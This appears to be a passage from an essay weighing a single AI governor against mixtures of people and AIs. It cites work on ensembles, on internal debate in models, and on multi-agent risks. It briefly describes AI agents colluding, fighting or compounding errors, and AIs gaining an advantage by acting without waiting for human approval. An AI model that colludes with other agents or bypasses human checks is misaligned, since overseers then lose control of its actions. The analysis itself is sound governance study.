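Collina and colleagues compared 100 variants of an AI with a target set of moral judgments or film ratings. The best weighted mix had between 52 and 75 percent less error than the best single variant. But a plain average did much worse than the weighted mix, and on films it did worse than the best single variant. The researchers needed examples of the right answers to find good weights. A city that gave each advisor one vote would weight them all equally, so it could not count on the same benefit.

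### Plural intelligence inside one AI

Contrasting a mixture of people and AIs with one superintelligent mind may be misleading. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, argue that intelligence has always been social, and that the next large advance will come from many people and AIs working together. They cite their finding that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like an internal debate, in which different perspectives question and correct one another. Strengthening this conversational pattern improved the models' accuracy on hard problems.

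*From AGI to ASI* also treats large groups of AI agents as a possible route to superintelligence, but it lists three others: scaling up current methods, new kinds of AI, and AIs that improve themselves. Evans and colleagues are therefore too confident when they call the idea of a single superintelligent mind almost certainly wrong.

Even if Evans and colleagues are right about how intelligence works, a model that debates with itself can still be a single governor. All the voices come from the same training, and whoever controls the model controls all of them. The debate may correct a mistake in reasoning, but it offers little protection if the model's aims are bad. They recognise this danger and propose that different branches of government have their own AIs with distinct values. For instance, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's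 AI might review risk assessments made by another agency's AI.

### What more participants cost

Each additional check can also block a good plan. Suppose five independent reviewers each approve 90 percent of good plans and 10 percent of bad ones. If all five must approve, only one bad plan in 100,000 passes, but 41 percent of good plans are blocked. If three approvals are enough, 99 percent of good plans pass, along with almost 1 percent of bad ones. In the earlier example, cutting the mixture's benefit from 80 to 59 hardly changes the comparison with the governor, because the possible loss of 10,000 matters so much more. For decisions with little at stake, the delay and deadlock could easily do more harm than the mistakes they prevent.

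Mixtures can also fail in ways that a single governor cannot. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides these failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal get in one another's way, as when a traffic AI closes the road that an ambulance AI has chosen. Conflict occurs when agents have different goals, even if each is perfectly aligned, because an agent that faithfully serves the north of a city may fight one that faithfully serves the south. Small errors can also spread from agent to agent and grow into large ones.

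The expected-value calculation should include these failures. If the mixture's safeguards fail together in 0.5 percent of cases, but fights or chain reactions between its agents cause an equally large disaster in another 4.5 percent, the city would be slightly better off with the single governor.

Competition may also weaken the safeguards. Hammond and colleagues expect AIs that act on their own to have an advantage over those that wait for people. A city that takes a month to consult its residents could lose an employer to a neighbouring city whose AI makes an offer within a minute. Each city then has a reason to drop its checks, even if all the cities would be safer keeping theirs.
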